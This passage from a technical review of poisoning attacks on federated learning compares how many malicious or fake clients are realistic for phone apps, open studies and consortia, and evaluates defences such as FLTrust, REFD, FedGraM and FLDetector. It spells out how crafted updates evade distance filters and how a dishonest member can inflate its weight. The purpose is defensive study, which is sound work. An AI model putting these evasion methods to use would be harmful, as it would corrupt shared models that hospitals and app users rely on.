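| 50 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 197 | 0.02% |

Sampling more clients per round makes a round more likely to include a malicious one, but gives each client's update less weight. The smaller weight protects the model if the server uses a robust aggregation rule or limits the norm of updates. Under a plain average with no limit, the attacker can offset it by sending a larger update.

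Rare selection also reduces what the attacker can learn. PoisonedFL and *XFED* both use the changes between successive global models to set the size of their updates. An attacker with 100 phones in a million would receive a global model about once every ten rounds, so the difference between one model it received and the next would cover about ten rounds of honest training. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the attacker saw practically every global model.

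### What the simulations measured

To test their argument, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated larger federations than most earlier studies. They divided FEMNIST among 34,000 clients, Purchase among 5,000 and CIFAR-10 among 1,000. They sampled 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two datasets, and trained for 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 500 on FEMNIST and Purchase.

They used LIE, the Fang attack, the attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and their own data poisoning and model poisoning attacks. For data poisoning, they gave malicious clients mislabelled examples and adjusted the number of examples to suit the aggregation rule. For model poisoning, they trained the global model to make more errors on the attacker's data, then scaled the resulting update to do as much damage as possible under that rule. This attacker has partial knowledge because it has only the compromised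 clients' data.

The table shows accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, which gives FEMNIST losses of two points from data poisoning and ten from model poisoning. The results section gives about five and two, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

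With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point at these shares of malicious clients. When 1% of clients were malicious, most attacks still lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a longer test with 0.1% malicious clients and 5,000 rounds, accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than five points with norm bounding. The attacks started to work when around 10% of clients were malicious.

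The results for robust rules fit the sampling arithmetic, but those for plain averaging need more caution. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even a plain average converges with high accuracy. They also multiply the malicious update by as much as $10^{20}$ and say that one such update completely ruins the model. Both statements can be true because they report the highest accuracy of each run, which a later collapse doesn't change.

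With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, the server would select a malicious client two or three times in 500 rounds on average. In about 8% of runs it would never select one, and in half it would select the first within about 140 rounds. The model has time to become fairly accurate before then. With 1,000 clients per round, the server would select a malicious client within seven rounds in half the runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that sampling more clients strengthens model poisoning against a plain average, and they mention production systems that sample up to 5,000.

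An operator could undo the damage by testing each new model and reverting to the last good one, but would have to do so repeatedly. Limiting the length of updates removes the problem and has almost no downside. The experiments therefore support the claim that large federations with simple protection are safe from a very small share of malicious clients, but not that averaging updates without a length limit is safe.

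The smallest shares also amount to less than one client in two of the three simulations. With 1,000 clients, 0.01% is a tenth of a client, and with 5,000 it is half of one. Presumably the share determined how often a malicious update appeared.

### Fake clients and late selection

Cao and Gong accept that compromising a large share of phones costs too much, but they argue that an attacker can enrol fake clients instead. They say one computer can emulate many fake clients, and no device owner or anti-malware program monitors them. The smallest share of fake clients they test, 1%, is still far above the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

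Each fake client costs little to create, but the number an attacker needs grows with the federation. Adding fake clients equal to 10% of the existing participants would take 100,000 on an app with a million participants and 100 million on one the size of Gboard. That many new participants might be noticeable even if each one passed as a phone.

Cao and Gong also object to judging a system by its average behaviour, because security depends on the worst case. They argue that a compromised client can do serious harm if the server selects it near the end of training, when little time remains to repair the model. They do not test this, and they call such a selection unlikely when few clients are compromised. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, the chance that the server selects at least one of them in the last ten rounds is 63% when it samples 1,000 phones per round and 5% when it samples 50. Late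 selection is therefore quite likely in a large system, though its effect depends on whether the server limits updates and whether the operator tests the final model before releasing it.

The objection to assuming fake clients is that the operator can refuse them. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already do, and say that a provider who can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. *XFED* favours compromised devices over fake clients, on the grounds that client verification is likely to catch many of the fakes.

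*Fake or Compromised?* attributes the disagreement to differences between kinds of deployment. It says that attackers can't enrol large numbers of fake clients in Gboard or Siri, but argues that apps built on third-party federated learning software are more exposed. A model trained on the users of a social network that already has many fake accounts would also be exposed.

The same paper proposes a mixed attacker for systems such as internet-connected cameras and routers. This attacker compromises a few genuine devices and trains a generative model on their data. The model then produces artificial examples for many fake clients, which have no data of their own. The fake clients can use these examples to estimate honest updates, as an attacker with real data would. The attack still depends on getting the fake clients past the operator's checks.

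Cao and Gong simulate a server that accepts every fake client, while Shejwalkar and colleagues assume one that accepts none, so neither has tested the checks meant to keep fake clients out. An operator would need to know how many fake clients get past its own checks.

### A 2026 study with 1% to 10% malicious clients

The more recent *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle range. It aims to measure how attacks perform under practical conditions, with 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of clients malicious. This range comes from earlier papers on backdoor attacks and is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

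They object to three common assumptions. Some attacks require benign clients' updates, which an attacker could hardly collect before the round's deadline. Others assume that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round. Many studies also assume that all clients have similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections.

To show how much fixed participation gives the attacker, they consider a federation of 100 clients in which the server samples ten per round. An attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability would have to control 71 of the 100. (This treats the ten draws as independent. Since the server can't pick the same client twice in a round, 69 would be enough.)

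They also calculate that the chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. That is the chance for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, 67% of rounds include at least one of them, and the chance that five rounds in a row do is about 13%. An attacker whose clients can stand in for one another is therefore much more likely to take part in consecutive rounds than the calculation suggests.

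Their simulations use this federation of 100 clients, with plain averaging and no defence. They cover images, text and tables, including hospital records and shopping histories. In the practical setting, clients have different mixes of data, slower devices do less training, and some clients disconnect before their update arrives. In the ideal setting, the data are IID (except on FEMNIST) and all devices and connections work equally well.

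Chen and colleagues published results only for backdoor attacks. They also implemented untargeted attacks, including LIE, Min-Max and the Fang attack, but left them out of the paper because the results were incomplete. In these untargeted attacks, the malicious clients could use only one another's updates.

In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost perfectly on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On the hospital records, one attack worked at every share of malicious clients, while three others did much worse. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on both text datasets. A larger share of malicious clients didn't always make an attack more effective. On the shopping histories, one attack was strong at one share but also made the model's ordinary accuracy collapse, which an operator would notice.

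Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the risk of poisoning, and attribute this partly to attackers being few and taking part irregularly. Their comparison can't establish that explanation, because the configurations they list cover the same shares of malicious clients in the ideal and practical settings. The settings differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the gap in results is evidence about those differences rather than the number of attackers. The gap also may not carry over to untargeted attacks, some of which become stronger when the clients' data differ.

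A federation of 100 clients is also a poor model of a phone app. If the server selects ten clients per round, one malicious client among them makes up 10% of the round, compared with 0.1% when the server samples 1,000. Even at the lowest malicious share, 1%, the attacker controls one client, which takes part in a tenth of all rounds and makes up 10% of the participants each time.

For untargeted attacks, the study's main contribution so far is its measure of damage. If $acc_t$ is the accuracy in round $t$ without an attack and $\widehat{acc}_t$ the accuracy with one, Chen and colleagues average the difference over $L$, the last tenth of the rounds:

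$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L}\left(acc_t - \widehat{acc}_t\right)$$

They also report how much the difference varies over those rounds. A model's earlier accuracy therefore doesn't count in its favor if its accuracy collapses late in training.

Of the 14 federated learning platforms in their software survey, 11 have no listed protection against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, include the robust rule Krum, and two of them also include Bulyan. Operators can add their own protection, so the survey doesn't measure how many deployed systems lack it.

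### Phones, volunteers and consortia

The same 20% share can mean 200,000 phones, a few dozen invented volunteers or a single hospital. The table gives an example of each.

| Setting | Total clients | What 20% means | Can the attacker use fake clients? | Data available to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 1,000,000 | 200,000 phones | Only if verification is weak | That of the compromised phones |
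| Study open to anonymous volunteers | 250 | 50 volunteers | Probably | None |
| Consortium | 5 | One member | Hardly | The member's own records |

In a phone app with working device checks, none of the published attacks looks practical at the shares of clients used in most experiments. In one of *XFED*'s tests on MNIST, controlling 5% of clients was enough to break FLAME and four other defences, but among a million phones, that would be 50,000. An attacker limited to 0.01% of clients would need either a server that averages updates without a defence or a flaw that exposed many devices at once.

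An open study is much easier to attack. In Huang and colleagues' example of research on a rare disease, volunteers join anonymously, so the organisers can't ask for identity documents or medical records. If 200 people take part, 50 fake clients would make up 20% of the federation. The organisers could check that each phone is genuine without learning who owns it, but a check that protects an app with a million users may not protect a small study. At $25 each, 50 phones cost $1,250, compared with $5 million for the 200,000 phones in the larger app.

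This is the setting in which attacks without data matter most, and the experiments with DFA and PoisonedFL resemble it fairly well in size.

The members of a consortium know one another and have usually signed a contract. Cao and Gong mention MELLODDY, a project in which pharmaceutical companies train models together for drug discovery. A stranger could hardly join it by registering a fake drug company. Shejwalkar and colleagues call model poisoning impractical in any such consortium, because the members have professionally maintained software and a dishonest one would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. An outsider would have to break in and remain undetected throughout training, whereas the typical data breach is brief and only copies information.

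They argue this from what such organisations are like, without citing any consortium's rules for admitting or checking members. They didn't test model poisoning in a consortium, but they did simulate 50 organisations whose customers or patients supply false data, either spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. The false data had a negligible effect even on a plain average because honest data far outweighed it, but each organisation was only 2% of the federation.

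Stuxnet, which *XFED* cites as an example of selective malware, interfered with industrial equipment inside a closed facility for a long time. It shows that intruders can cause lasting interference as well as steal data. But the operation was exceptionally expensive, so it doesn't show that a hospital is likely to face such interference.

### One member out of five

In the consortium of five, the attacker needs to control only one member, and the server selects that member in every round. A dishonest member doesn't have to break into anything. It has real data, receives every global model, and under plain averaging can work out the combined update of the other four after each round, so it may know more than an attacker who controls thousands of phones.

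Under FedAvg, one dishonest hospital out of five can get more than a fifth of the total weight by overstating how many examples it has. If the other four report 5,000 records each and it reports 20,000, it gets half the weight.

Results from experiments with 20 malicious clients out of 100 don't translate directly to one out of five. The median can be shifted about as far in both cases. If honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, one extreme value out of five shifts the median by about 0.30σ on average, and 20 out of 100 shift it by about 0.31σ. Against Krum, a lone attacker must stay closer to the mean, because it has no copies of its update to act as close neighbours. By the same calculation as for the Fang attack, its update could be no farther from the mean than about 1.0 times the typical distance of an honest update, compared with 1.28 times when 20 clients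 out of 100 cooperate.

The lone attacker also has only one hospital's data to estimate the direction of honest training. The previous round's combined update helps if that direction changes little between rounds. No experiment described so far tests an attacker who controls one of five members, has that member's data and sees every global model. This may be the most realistic untargeted attacker in a small consortium.

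The cross-silo tests in *XFED* have 40, 50 or 100 clients, so an attacker who controls 20% of them has compromised 8, 10 or 20 organisations. *XFED* calls breaching several secure organisations extremely difficult and coordinated attacks on consortia unrealistic. Its method removes the need for compromised clients to communicate, but the attacker still has to compromise at least eight organisations. The tests make more sense as a simulation of many small clients that all take part in every round.

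Members can also send bad updates by accident. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server can't distinguish an untargeted attack from a malfunction. A hospital may be more likely to mislabel its scans or install faulty software than to sabotage its partners. In a group of five, one faulty member would affect a fifth of the updates, so a small consortium has reason to protect itself even if it trusts all its members.

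### Evidence from deployed systems

The arguments for and against the practicality of these attacks rest on simulations and cost estimates. None of the papers by Shejwalkar and colleagues, Cao and Gong, or Chen and colleagues reports an untargeted attack on a deployed system. The attack on Gboard in *XFED* is hypothetical, and the malware that the paper cites did not target federated learning.

An attack that lowered a model's accuracy by only a few points could have gone unnoticed. Simulations don't show how many clients an attacker could control in a real deployment either. Companies keep their real training data private, so researchers use public benchmarks and choose the number of malicious clients themselves.

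## Defences against an attacker who sees no updates

An operator can often assume that an attacker doesn't see the benign updates and has little or no data, which helps some defences more than others. A server with its own task data can test updates on examples the attacker has never seen. The median and the trimmed mean benefit somewhat, because the attacker has to guess which way to push each parameter and wrong guesses reduce the damage. A filter that compares distances between updates benefits much less, since the attacker only needs an update of ordinary size to pass it.

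### Why distance filters let false updates through

Multi-Krum and Bulyan reject updates that lie far from the others. The attacker can find a suitable size for its update by comparing the last two global models. Whether an update of that size passes depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another.

Suppose every honest update is the sum of a part of length 1 that all clients share and a part of length 3 that reflects the client's own data. In a model with many parameters, the individual parts point in unrelated directions, so two honest updates are $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ apart. Averaging ten updates largely cancels the individual parts and leaves an aggregate of length $\sqrt{1 + 9/10} \approx 1.4$. An attacker who sends an update of length 1.4 pointing directly against the shared part is $\sqrt{(1 + 1.4)^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.8$ from each honest update. The false update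 is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so a distance filter would be more likely to reject an honest client than the attacker.

If the clients' data were more alike, the individual part might have a length of only 1. Two honest updates would then be 1.4 apart, while the same attack would be 2.3 from each and stand out. Huang and colleagues likewise found that their attacks could barely deviate on IID data without being noticed. They also expect small updates to blend in best once training begins to converge, because honest models then stay close to the last global model.

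The server could make its filter stricter, but it would then reject more honest clients with unusual data.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

In FLTrust, the server holds a small, clean dataset for the task. Each round it trains the global model on this dataset, as a client would, and obtains its own update $g_0$. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, each client's update $g_i$ then gets a trust score

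$$S_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

Suppose the server's update is (2, 0), an honest client sends (1.6, 1.2), and two malicious clients send (−20, 0) and (6, −8). The honest update has a cosine of 0.8 with the server's, which is its score. The first malicious update points the opposite way and gets a score of zero. The second gets a score of 0.6, and the server shortens it from length 10 to length 2, giving (1.2, −1.6). The average weighted by these scores is (1.43, 0). The attacker gained nothing from the second update's extra length, but the update still stopped the second parameter from rising.

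An attacker who doesn't know the honest direction should do badly against this rule. With a million parameters, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative, with the server's update, so it gets almost no weight if honest updates have much higher cosines. In the example with shared and individual parts of lengths 1 and 3, an honest update would have a cosine of 0.1 with a server update whose parts have the same lengths.

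But in Xie and colleagues' tests, genuine updates had an average score of only 0.007, slightly lower than PoisonedFL's. By the same calculation, a cosine of 0.007 means that an update's individual part is about 12 times as long as its shared part, so the server's update was a very poor guide to the honest direction. FLTrust did better against XFED, which lowered its accuracy on MNIST by about seven points.

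Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, doubt that such a reference update works in federated learning, because with non-IID data the honest updates also differ from the server's. They left these defences out of their experiments, so they didn't test this.

### Scoring a model by its predictions

Huang and colleagues designed REFD to stop their own attack, DFA. The server runs each client's model on a reference dataset with equal numbers of images from every class, and counts how many images the model assigns to each class. If $A_i$ is the list of these counts for client $i$, the balance value is

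$$B_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{std}(A_i)}$$

or 1 if all the counts are equal. The confidence value $V_i$ is the probability the model gives to its preferred class, averaged over all images. The two combine into a score

$$D_i = (1 + \alpha^2)\,\frac{B_i V_i}{\alpha^2 B_i + V_i}$$

where $\alpha$ weighs one value against the other. Huang and colleagues set it to 1. The server discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring models each round and averages the rest.

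The table works out the score for 1,000 reference images in ten classes.

| Images assigned to each class | Standard deviation | Balance value | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in five classes, 110 in the other five | 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| The same | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 300 in one class, about 78 in each of the others | 67 | 0.015 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| All 1,000 in one class | 300 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.007 |

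The score is far more sensitive to bias than to low confidence. Cutting confidence from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers it by a quarter, while putting every image in one class brings it under 0.01. The imbalance also grows with the size of the reference dataset, because the server computes it from counts rather than percentages. With 10,000 images, as in the main experiments, the first two models in the table would score 0.0198 and 0.0190, so confidence would hardly matter.

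The score also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. A model that confidently calls every shirt a coat and every coat a shirt would score very well. REFD's server has the correct labels, so it could check accuracy too.

Huang and colleagues tested REFD with 20% malicious clients and had the server discard two of the ten models each round. On Fashion-MNIST with very uneven data (β = 0.1), accuracy with REFD was more than 70% under DFA-R and nearly 75% under DFA-G, compared with about 40% with Bulyan. REFD was at least twice as accurate as Bulyan on non-IID CIFAR-10, and the two defences did about equally well on IID Fashion-MNIST. At β = 0.5, Fashion-MNIST accuracy was 82% without attack or defence. With REFD, it fell by less than two points under DFA-G but by about ten under DFA-R. This fits the arithmetic above, since DFA-R is the variant that the confidence value was meant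 to catch.

The comparison with Bulyan somewhat overstates REFD's advantage. Bulyan isn't designed for two malicious clients out of ten, and on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.5, Multi-Krum and the median both kept slightly more accuracy under DFA than Bulyan did. Huang and colleagues did not compare REFD with FLTrust, which also relies on reference data.

Of the defences tested, REFD was the best against LIE and the second best against the Fang attack. It did worse than other defences against Min-Max, although the paper lists Min-Max among the attacks that the balance value should catch. The paper attributes this to Min-Max's scaling, which changes balance and confidence very little, and recommends combining REFD with other defences. An attacker without data or benign updates can't run Min-Max, so this weakness matters mainly against better-informed attackers.

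REFD may also reject honest clients. The third model in the table could come from a client whose photos are mostly of one kind, and the server would discard it before the much less confident model in the second row. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that honest models can also have low confidence early in training. And because the server always discards two models, at least one of them is honest whenever it has drawn fewer than two malicious clients, which happens in 36% of rounds when 20 of the 100 clients are malicious. The good results at β = 0.1 suggest that these rejections don't ruin overall accuracy, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model works for people with unusual data, whose examples it may never learn from.

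### Defences that need very little data

The most direct test of a client's model is its accuracy on reference data, but measuring accuracy precisely takes many examples. With 100 examples, a measured accuracy of around 50% is typically off by about five points. In *FedGraM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a measure that needs only one example per class. They found that early in training, this measure separated clients' models better with ten images than accuracy did with 100.

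The measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input before its last layers choose a class. A good model gives different classes clearly different embeddings. For each client's model, the server computes one embedding per class, scales each to length 1, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $P$. It then computes

$$G = P P^T$$

Each entry of $G$ is the cosine between the embeddings of two classes. With ten classes, the norm of $G$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ if all the embeddings are at right angles to each other and 10 if the model gives every class the same embedding. The server discards the 30% of models with the highest norms and averages the rest.

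Wu and colleagues simulated 500 clients and selected 50 per round. With 15% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, FedGraM reached 72.6% accuracy under LIE and 73.1% under Min-Max, while the trimmed mean reached 48.8% and 50.8%. FedGraM also did well against MPAF, but Wu and colleagues did not test it against DFA or PoisonedFL. By default 10% of clients were malicious, so the server usually discarded 15 models to remove about five malicious ones. On CIFAR-10, discarding that many reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked.

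FedGraM's reference dataset has to cover all the classes. When some were missing, FedGraM failed against Min-Sum on all three datasets. An attacker who knows that the server uses FedGraM can also get around it. Wu and colleagues had malicious clients train their models to spread embeddings as far apart as possible, regardless of class. With fairly even data, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to 22%. When the server took the trimmed mean of the remaining models instead of their average, accuracy was 72%, because the malicious models differ a lot from honest ones. The trimmed mean also guards against changes confined to the last layers, which the norm can't reveal.

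In Yue and colleagues' defence, the server applies several aggregation rules to the same updates in every round, tests each resulting global model on a small reference dataset, and keeps the best one. They tried this with 30 clients on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and smartphone sensor data. No single rule was best in every case, and the combined defence avoided the large losses that each rule suffered under some attack. A reference dataset of 100 examples was usually enough, and 1,000 brought little further improvement. With only ten, the server sometimes did worse than if it had picked a rule at random. They also designed an attack, Trapsetter, that lowered accuracy by 8–10% more than other attacks did, so they don't consider existing defences secure.

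### Following clients over time

FLDetector needs no reference data. It relies on an honest client's updates being fairly predictable, because the client computes them all from the same local dataset. As *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, the server predicts each client's next update using the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. It then measures how far the real update is from the prediction. If the clients appear to fall into more than one group, the server splits them into two groups and treats one group as malicious.

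For example, if the server predicts 0.9 for some parameter, an update of 1.0 differs from the prediction by 0.1, and an update of −1.0 differs by 1.9. An attacker who crafts each update from scratch tends to have larger errors. Xie and colleagues found that an attacker can evade FLDetector by keeping its updates consistent from round to round.

FLDetector also needs repeated updates from each client. In a consortium, every member takes part in every round, so the server soon has a long record of each. If a server samples 1,000 of a million phones per round, it selects any given phone about once in 1,000 rounds, and a prediction based on an update that old is of little use. In a study with anonymous participants, a rejected client might return under a new name. Mármol Campos and colleagues also consider that the method requires too much computation for devices with little computing power.

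Mármol Campos and colleagues' own defence, FLAegis, uses data from a single round and doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious. It converts each client's parameters into a string of letters, each standing for a range of values, which removes small differences and makes large ones clearer. It then groups clients by the similarity of their strings. If there is more than one group, the server splits the clients into two final groups and removes the smaller. A robust aggregation rule limits the harm from any malicious clients that remain. They report better detection and accuracy than earlier defences on non-IID data. However, the smaller group could consist of honest clients with unusual data, and if most clients in a round are malicious, the server removes the honest ones.

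### The 2025 benchmark

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose which attacks to test it against and which other defences to compare it with, so a common benchmark is useful. Zhang and colleagues tested every pairing of attack and defence on two datasets, with two training methods and both IID and non-IID data, for 2,040 combinations in all. The table gives average accuracy under eight model-poisoning attacks. The non-IID columns are for clients that take one training step per round, the harder of the two training methods. DnC, a defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the updates furthest out along it.

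| Defence | MNIST, all settings | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, all settings | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (no defence) | 62.4% | 47.0% | 57.2% | 51.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 39.8% | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Median | 72.5% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 46.0% | 64.6% | 46.0% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 43.3% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 61.8% | 65.4% | 63.5% |
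| FLAME | 76.6% | 55.0% | 67.4% | 51.7% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 52.3% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 88.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% |

On MNIST, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did worse on average than no defence. FLTrust did best in every column of the results table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust on non-IID data, and FLTrust is the clearest exception.

In a further test on MNIST, the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%. Accuracy fell by about one point with FLTrust and DnC, about 20 with FLAME and about 35 with Krum. FLTrust scores each update by comparing it with the server's own, so it doesn't need most clients to be honest.

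These results don't support Yue and colleagues' doubts about non-IID data, but the conditions were favourable. The server's dataset came from the same distribution as the clients' combined data, and all clients took part in every round. The benchmark also leaves out MPAF, PoisonedFL and DFA, and the only attacks it includes that don't need to see other clients' updates are crude ones, such as random noise and reversed updates. FLTrust is therefore the best-supported defence against attackers in general, but its record against attackers without data is mixed.

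### Whether the server should hold task data

Defences that give the server data need only a small amount. FedGraM needs ten images for a ten-class task, Yue and colleagues used 100 examples, and REFD worked about as well with 1,000 images as with 10,000. An operator could get that many from paid volunteers or public sources without using anyone's private data. This matters because people use federated learning when they can't or don't want to gather data in one place.

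The bigger problem is that the reference data may not resemble the clients' data. A biased reference dataset misleads the server just as biased data mislead an attacker. In most of the experiments, the reference data come from the same benchmark as the clients' data, which avoids this problem. Balance is also harder to define outside simple classification. A keyboard model should predict common words far more often than rare ones, so REFD's balance value would penalise a good model.

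Wu and colleagues suggest two ways to get reference data. One of the data owners could act as the server, which suits a consortium of hospitals, or all clients could contribute to a shared public dataset. The shared dataset is risky in an open federation because malicious clients could contribute to it, and with one image per class, a single false image would affect every comparison. In a study of a rare disease, the participants might also refuse to publish even a few records. A clinic that treats such patients could hold the reference data instead, if some of the patients consent.

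### Secrecy and inspection

Krum, FLTrust, REFD, FedGraM and FLDetector all examine individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. An operator who uses secure aggregation to protect clients' privacy therefore can't apply any of these defences directly.

One compromise is to sort clients into random groups and use secure aggregation within each group, so that the server sees one sum per group and can compare the sums. If 1,000 clients form 100 groups of ten and 0.1% of the clients are malicious, about one group is affected and the median of the group sums is safe. If 20% are malicious, only 11% of groups have no malicious clients, which is too few for the comparison to help. The clients also lose some privacy, because each update is hidden among ten instead of 1,000.

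Clients can also send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a value meets some condition without revealing the value. The server can use the proof to verify that the norm (length) of a masked update is within a set limit, so norm bounding can work with secure aggregation. Norm bounding is enough when a very small share of clients are malicious, but it did not stop PoisonedFL.

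More elaborate checks can use two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The servers can then jointly compute distances or cosines without either seeing the update, provided they don't share the parts they receive. Krum and FLTrust mainly need calculations of this kind. REFD and FedGraM run a whole neural network for every client, which takes far more computation when the parameters are hidden.

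Under secure aggregation, the server can still test each new global model and discard the round if accuracy drops sharply, but this works only when malicious clients rarely take part. In the federation that Huang and colleagues simulated, about nine rounds in ten include at least one malicious client, so the server would either discard most rounds or accept considerable damage.

### Keeping malicious clients out

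Admission control limits the number of malicious clients regardless of what the attacker knows. It is especially relevant to MPAF, PoisonedFL and DFA, which rely on fake clients.

Suppose an attacker tries to add 50 fake clients to a study with 200 genuine volunteers, and the server draws ten participants per round. If all 50 get in, more than 60% of rounds include at least two fakes. If the checks stop nine out of ten, five get in, and only about 2% of rounds include at least two. A robust rule that tolerates one malicious client in ten would then be within its limit in almost every round. Keeping fakes out also matters for defences with proven guarantees, because, as Xie and colleagues note, the accuracy such a defence can guarantee falls to zero once a moderate number of clients are malicious.

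A server can check clients through device attestation, in which a protected part of the phone's hardware signs a statement that the device is genuine and runs unmodified software. The server accepts updates only from phones that provide this statement. An emulated phone on a laptop lacks the hardware, so the attacker must buy or take over real devices. If the statement also covers the training app, the attacker can't easily replace the app's updates with crafted ones. The attacker can still feed the app false data, though this did less damage than crafted updates in simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

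Someone who finds a flaw in one phone model's protection could get past attestation on every phone of that model, and attestation may exclude honest people with older devices. It also doesn't stop an attacker from buying enough cheap phones to flood a small study. For such a study, the organisers could ask clinics to give each patient a single-use code. The code would show that a participant is a patient, which attestation can't do, without identifying them to the organisers.

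Neither check helps a consortium with a dishonest member, because that member is entitled to take part. The server therefore has to judge the updates themselves. With five members, it can compare each update with only four others, so a small reference dataset is especially useful.
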